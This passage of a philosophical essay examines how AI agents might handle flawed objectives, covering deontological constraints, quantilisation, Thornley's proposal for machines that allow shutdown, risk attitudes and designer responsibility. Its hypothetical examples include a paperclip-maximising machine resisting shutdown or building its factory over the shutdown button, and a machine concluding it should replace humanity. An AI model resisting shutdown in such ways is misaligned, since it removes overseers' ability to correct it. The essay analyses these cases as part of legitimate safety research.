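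Constraints also need a rule for risk. Driving to the supermarket carries a tiny chance of killing someone, and a machine that could never take such a chance would be useless. Barrington suggests that the machine should first calculate how much each act is expected to violate its duties, round the result, and use expected value to choose among acts that tie. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person counts as zero. The same chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, so the machine refuses to take it.

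This rule violates the sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but none to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Pulling the trigger would kill Amber but save many other people if the loaded chamber is next, and would only frighten her otherwise. If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to fire, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to. But when he doesn't know, the expected number of killings is 0.01, which rounds to zero, so the chance of saving many people leads him to fire. He would therefore prefer not to look in the chamber, even for free.

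Barrington argues that violating the principle would not make such machines irrational, and that their environment would not push them to discard their duties and become maximisers. The first claim is debatable, since Ronnie's preference for ignorance looks like a defect. But a machine that was slightly irrational in cases like Ronnie's might still be much safer than a consistent one with Aidan's objective.

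In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro (2024) argues that machines governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, although deontology looks safer because many versions of it forbid harm. D’Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment, in which plausible moral rules guide a machine's behaviour, from safety, in which the machine doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. An abusive chatbot that talks only to a few researchers who ignore its insults is safe but immoral. A consequentialist machine might follow a respectable moral theory and still kill test subjects for the greater good.

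A principle against harm could become dangerous. Suppose a machine gives much more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits. Because every human life contains some suffering, and people who are never born don't miss its pleasures, the machine might conclude that people ought not to have children, and act to prevent it. A moderate deontology, which lets enough good outweigh a constraint, has a different weakness. If the machine measures the good by a flawed V, it will override the constraint when V most exaggerates the benefits.

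Barrington's proposal partly escapes these objections, because it prohibits particular catastrophic acts no matter how much value they would produce. But D'Alessandro still gives us reason not to assume that a machine with a good moral theory can do without such prohibitions. To trust its judgement about an extreme act, we would have to believe that we chose the right rules, that training instilled them, that the machine can apply them, and that it can approximate them when it can't. If each were independently 90 per cent likely, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that all four held. D'Alessandro therefore thinks safety should take priority over the moral theory when they conflict and the harm could be catastrophic, especially since extinction, unlike a precaution, can't be reversed.

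### Preferences only between lives of equal length

People can also limit the harm from a flawed objective by shutting the machine down, if it lets them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving machines incomplete preferences so that they allow shutdown. Thornley would train the machine to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the machine from startup to shutdown. It would choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one was.

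This violates completeness, but people often have incomplete preferences too. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio ice cream and either plain mint or mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Numerical values can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both mint flavours, while mint with chips would have to be higher than plain mint.

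A trader might try to exploit this person by swapping her mint with chips for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint, leaving her with something worse than she started with. Thornley replies that she can use resolute choice, which Zhao also relied on to defend a policy of gambling. She plans not to end up with plain mint if she could have kept the mint with chips, so she refuses the second swap. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices like this, but Thornley cares only about whether engineers can train a machine to do it.

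His main example is a badly misaligned machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows people to shut it down, it will probably run for one step but may run for two. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but will probably run for two steps. The table gives the total number of paperclips for each run length, with the probability of that length in brackets.

| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Expected total | Sum ignoring probabilities |
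|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow shutdown** | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Resist shutdown** | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) | 1.8 | 2 |

A machine that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's machine compares the options separately for each of the two lengths of time it might run, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases. Resisting only makes the machine more likely to run longer, and it has no preference for running longer.

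The machine doesn't choose at random here, because either option might lead to either length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, it will never give anything up merely to change the probabilities of different lengths. With a few more assumptions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring those probabilities, as in the last column, like someone who is certain she can't affect when she will die.

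The proposal works with almost any preferences between trajectories of equal length, so it can work even when designers don't know how V is wrong. The pattern it requires is also simple. Thornley's training method gives the machine a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length when it can't remember its earlier choices. He and his colleagues found that this worked well in some simple agents.

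There are exceptions. A paperclip machine might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so people need several ways to switch it off. It might also treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. If surviving after resisting suggested that it could make ten paperclips in the second step, resisting would come out ahead by 10 to 4 in the last column. Thornley replies that surviving after almost no resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. Such a machine would therefore resist only feebly, which would hardly improve its chances of surviving.

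Ignoring the probability of shutdown can also make the machine less useful. Thornley describes a choice between earning $1 for the user immediately and investing for a return of $3 in the next step. The machine adds what each option earns if it is shut down before the next step to what it earns if it is still running, giving both cases equal weight. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. That is sensible if it will almost certainly still be running, but it would also invest if it had a 99 per cent chance of being shut down first, when investing would be worth only 3 cents in expectation. Engineers can train it to give less weight to longer runs, but they have to guess in advance how long it is likely to run.

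A machine that accepts shutdown can still do harm before anyone shuts it down. If the irrigation controller had preferences of this kind and still maximised yield, it would pump groundwater until someone noticed the salt and switched it off. The proposal makes a mistake easier to stop, but that helps only if people discover the mistake in time.

### Is this still maximising expected value?

Under all three proposals, the agent does not maximise expected V. It may still maximise expected U, depending on what it knows about the errors in V.

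An agent with a good model of those errors would have no need to quantilise. By Spencer's result, choosing at random can't have a higher expected value than choosing the best act. In the loophole model, such an agent would know that ordinary options hardly ever score above 5 and recognise a score of 100 as an error. If it examined 1,000 options, discarded any that scored 100 and took the best of the rest, it would get an average U of about 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the quantiliser. On this reading, quantilisation departs from maximising expected true value and gives up a lot of it.

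The other reading applies to an agent that can rank acts only by V. Spencer's result doesn't cover such an agent if we score its choices by U. In the loophole model, quantilising with q = 0.1 has a higher expected U than either copying the trusted distribution or choosing only the options with the highest V. Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues' theorem about mild optimisation, is similarly encouraging. A rule that doesn't itself maximise anything can therefore be the better choice by expected true value.

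Constraints also allow both readings. With odds of 1,000 to 1 against Aidan's being right, maximising expected U already forbids the killing unless the claimed benefit is more than 1,000 times the harm. A flawed objective could produce a claim that large, but larger claims may also be less credible. If a claimed benefit of G times the harm has a probability below 1/(G + 1) of being correct, acting on it has negative expected value, however large G is. An absolute constraint then leads to the same choice as maximising expected U, without relying on the machine to do the calculation.

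But Barrington also wants constraints to bind a machine that is right about value. He imagines that the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could instead support a million other beings, each ten times happier. A machine might correctly conclude that replacing humanity would produce more wellbeing. A constraint against replacing humanity sacrifices true value if wellbeing is all that matters, but probably not if U is what people want, because hardly anyone wants humanity replaced.

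Thornley's machine can differ from a maximiser of expected U even when both allow for error. Suppose people order a machine to stop, and their order gives no evidence about whether its objective is flawed. Continuing is worth 5 if the objective is sound and −100 if it is flawed. With a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, resisting has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so both machines should stop. With a 1 per cent chance, it has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95. A maximiser of expected U would then resist if doing so sacrificed little enough value, while Thornley's machine would still stop if resisting sacrificed any. Defending Thornley's machine on grounds of expected true value requires arguing that machines are too likely to misjudge the chance of a flaw for people to rely on their estimates.

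Sometimes nobody can say how likely V is to be wrong, or by how much. Quantilisation can still be attractive then, because its bound holds for every possible pattern of harm, provided that ordinary acts do little harm in expectation. But someone who chooses it for that reason is guarding against the worst case rather than maximising expected true value. Harry did the same when he chose the treatment with the least bad worst outcome.

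## Does "should" address the agent or its designers?

An engineer decides whether a machine will maximise, quantilise or follow absolute constraints, usually before the machine has made any choices. So someone who asks whether it should maximise expected value may be asking how the machine should act, or what rule its designers should build into it. After the machine has acted, people also ask whether it or its designers chose correctly. Each of these questions can be answered in terms of actual or expected value, and the two answers can differ.

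### Choosing a rule for the machine

The irrigation controller will face a dry season but has no forecast. It should open the dam if the standard is actual value, but run the drip lines if the standard is expected value.

The engineer chooses a controller rather than a plan. Suppose he can install either a fixed controller that always runs the drip lines, which is worth 5 a season to the farming cooperative, or a learning controller that gets a reliable forecast and works out what the members want. The learning controller averages 7.5 a season if it learns correctly, but −30 if it fails and learns to maximise yield alone. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, its expected value is 0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 30 = 3.75, so the engineer should install the fixed one. He should prefer the learning controller only if its chance of failure is below one in 15.

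Suppose, however, that the learning controller would in fact have learned correctly. It would then have opened the dam and brought the members 10, so judged by actual value, the engineer should have installed it.

| | By actual value | By expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **What should a controller without a forecast do?** | Open the dam | Run the drip lines |
| **Which controller should the engineer install?** | The learning one | The fixed one |
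| **Was he right to install the fixed one?** | No | Yes |

If a reliable forecast of a dry season arrives, opening the dam becomes better by both standards, but the fixed controller will keep running the drip lines. The engineer's decision to build this controller still maximised expected true value, even though some of the controller's actions do not.

Bales's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure explains how this can be sensible. The engineer uses expected U to choose a rule, and the machine follows it without calculating expected U. De Luca-Baratta (2019) attributes a similar view to the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who judged acts afterwards by whether they maximised pleasure but did not expect people to calculate this before every decision.

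The fixed rule is justified only while the engineer has to rely on the controller. If he is there when the forecast arrives and he trusts it, he should open the dam himself, because his doubt was about the controller's ability to learn, not about the dam.

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0* mentions an argument by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that starts from the premise that robots are not really moral agents. If so, the controller has no duties and only people can do wrong. We can still say what the controller "should" do, meaning which act would best serve the members, just as we can say which move a chess program should have played.

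Companies that build AI models also have to choose between fixed rules and judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it mostly wants its model, Claude, to weigh considerations for itself, partly because rules might not cover every situation. It compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists, but it also sets some hard constraints on what Claude may do. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended, a risk similar to the one that led the engineer to choose the fixed controller.

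### For whom does the machine choose?

Designers who want a machine to follow consequentialism still have to decide how it should treat risk and how to set the theory's many "free variables". *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses these variables, on which people's intuitions conflict.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the usual approach settles this question with little discussion. Designers write an objective and program or train the machine to maximise the objective's expected value, which makes the machine risk neutral about whatever the objective measures. If the objective counts every life equally, for example, the machine can't be risk averse about lives.

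Thoma thinks people may reasonably be cautious in such cases. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral machine sends the team to the second, because the expected number saved there is 1.5, and would do so even if the chance of success were only 34 per cent. Thoma expects many human coordinators to save the one person for certain, and doesn't find this irrational or immoral.

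Whether the machine should do the same depends on whom it is acting for, a question Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. It might act for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the coordinator who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control the choices of many machines at once.

A coordinator will rarely face this dilemma more than once, but a designer decides what every centre using the software will do. Thoma imagines a hundred such choices with independent risks. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that caution would be unreasonable for the designer, even though it was reasonable for the coordinator.

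A self-driving car raises the same problem. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A single driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200.

The aggregate and individual perspectives conflict less when machines affect one another. As LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) explains, from the aggregate perspective we can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody, while from the individual perspective we take other cars' behaviour as given. A driver who wants to avoid traffic jams may therefore welcome a common rule. But the risks in Thoma's examples are independent, so a common rule doesn't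 improve any one machine's options and only makes a cautious user's machine take a gamble she would have refused.

Zhao's argument about groups may still persuade a coordinator who cares how many people survive across the whole country, but not one who thinks she is responsible only for the people in her own area.

In favour of the users' perspective, Thoma argues that reasonable people disagree about risk, so governments and companies should perhaps avoid imposing one attitude on everyone. Users may also feel responsible for what their machines do, and often have to live with the memory of an accident. Some philosophers want users to be able to adjust their machines' ethical settings, which Thoma thinks would have to include settings for risk.

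Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, similarly distinguish a "proxy agent", which copies its user's attitude to risk, from an "off-the-shelf tool", whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Under Lara Buchak's principle, a developer who doesn't know the user's attitude should adopt the most cautious one that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can harm people too, since a client whose financial adviser is too careful may miss out on gains she would have valued.

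The main argument for the designers' perspective is that designers determine many choices at once. If they build a cautious machine for each user, they will almost certainly save fewer people overall. But if they build risk-neutral machines, they impose choices that many people would reject even after careful thought, in matters people used to decide for themselves. Thoma thinks both options have serious drawbacks, but that designers have to adopt one perspective because they can't give a machine two conflicting attitudes to risk.

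### One flaw in a thousand copies

Thoma's argument for risk neutrality assumes that the gambles are independent. Suppose 1,000 rescue centres use the same software, and each faces the choice between the two accidents. If the gambles are independent, always going to the second accident saves 1,500 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 47. The chance of saving fewer than 1,000, the number the cautious rule would save, is less than one in a trillion trillion.

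Suppose the designers built the software to maximise the number of victims its teams reach. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that victims of accidents like the second are beyond help by the time anyone reaches them. If so, every copy of the software makes the same mistake of counting victims who cannot be saved.

| | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
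| **One gamble** | 1.5 | 50% |
| **1,000 independent gambles** | 1,500 | almost 0% |
| **1,000 gambles, 10% chance of a shared flaw** | 1,350 | 10% |
| **1,000 gambles that all succeed or all fail** | 1,500 | 50% |

Adding more copies can't reduce the risk in the third row below 10 per cent. In general, if each gamble has a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average result of n gambles has a standard deviation of:

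σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. In the third row, σ is about 1.5 and ρ is only about 0.09, yet the average over 1,000 gambles has a standard deviation of 0.45 lives, compared with 0.05 if the gambles were independent.

A risk-neutral designer would still choose the gamble, since 1,350 is more than 1,000. But a cautious designer, whom Thoma's argument was also meant to persuade, can reasonably object to a one-in-ten chance of saving nobody at a thousand accidents. If the flaw also made each gamble kill four people, the average would fall to 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 4,000 = 950, and even a risk-neutral designer should choose the cautious rule.

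Copies of an AI model share its flaws. Willison (2024) quotes Jason D. Clinton of Anthropic, who explained that every server running Claude loads the same model file, which never changes once loaded. Some of the copies' errors may still be independent, because the copies receive different requests.

Because the copies share a flaw, designers may be able to discover it by testing a few. Suppose they let the software handle ten accidents first, and switch to the cautious rule if none of the ten gambles saves anyone. If the objective is sound, the chance of ten failures in a row is only about one in 1,000. This trial raises the average number saved from 1,350 to about 1,449. It works because the designers can quickly see whether anyone has survived. By contrast, a short trial of the irrigation controller might not reveal the salt slowly building up in the neighbours' wells.

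### Judging designers afterwards

Two hypothetical engineers work for different cooperatives. The careful one consults the members, tests his controller and restricts it to the drip lines, but a pipe that has passed every inspection bursts and floods a house. The careless one scores his controller on yield without consulting anyone. His groundwater pump happens to break, so the controller opens the dam instead. Because the season is dry, nobody's house floods, and the members get the best result available.

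An objective consequentialist has to say that the careless engineer's choice was right and, if another controller would have avoided the flood, that the careful engineer's was wrong. A prospectivist says the reverse. Both can still blame the careless engineer, because Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame lets an objectivist condemn him for a choice that was in fact right.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness, which is knowing about a risk and not taking adequate precautions, from negligence, which is being unaware of a risk that one perhaps should have known about. If the engineer knew that yield left out the drinking water and the wells, he was reckless. If he never thought about them, he was negligent, and yield may have looked like a good objective on the evidence he had. A prospectivist can still criticise his earlier decision not to consult the members, because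 asking them would have taken little effort and could have changed his choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly hold that developers have a duty to test AI systems extensively before deploying them.

The people at risk may have a complaint even when nothing goes wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who makes a reckless bet with a client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing she values if she cares only about money, but she has lost something if she also cares about not having such risks taken with her savings. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas 2025) describes people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system as being at risk of being "wronged or harmed" if that person fails in their responsibilities. The careless engineer may have wronged the villagers without harming them.

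The careful engineer resembles a scientist in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* who is normally careful but breaks a glass tube of toxins when a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles. She caused the accident, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Designers can't always use this defence because, as the Prindle Institute points out, they have time to think ahead, unlike drivers. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible for harms that nobody foresaw. On the expected-value view, the answer should depend partly on whether the designers could have foreseen the harms.

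The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what an autonomous machine does, because neither its developers nor its user can fully control it, and it makes no sense to hold the machine itself responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a reply by Sven Nyholm, who thinks people often act together with the machines they supervise. In his analogy, an adult who sends a child with a gun to rob a bank and supervises the robbery is responsible for it, even though the child does most of the work.

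Thoma thinks it may be unfair to divide responsibility between users and designers. If designers build cautious cars because users prefer them, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths overall. If they build risk-neutral cars, it seems unfair to blame a user when her car takes a gamble she would have refused.

Thoma cites Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who point out that luck partly determines whether a self-driving car ever faces a dangerous situation and whether it then hurts anyone. Blaming only the owners whose cars cause harm seems unfair, since other owners used their cars in the same way. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users responsible as a group, and Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid this unfairness.

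When the risks are independent, luck affects a manufacturer of many copies much less than any one user, because the manufacturer's overall results will be close to what it should have expected. Judging its choice of rule by actual value will then usually give the same verdict as judging it by expected value. But if every copy shares a flaw, the manufacturer's results depend on luck again. In the rescue example, equally careful designers with the same evidence have a 90 per cent chance of saving about 1,500 people and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody.
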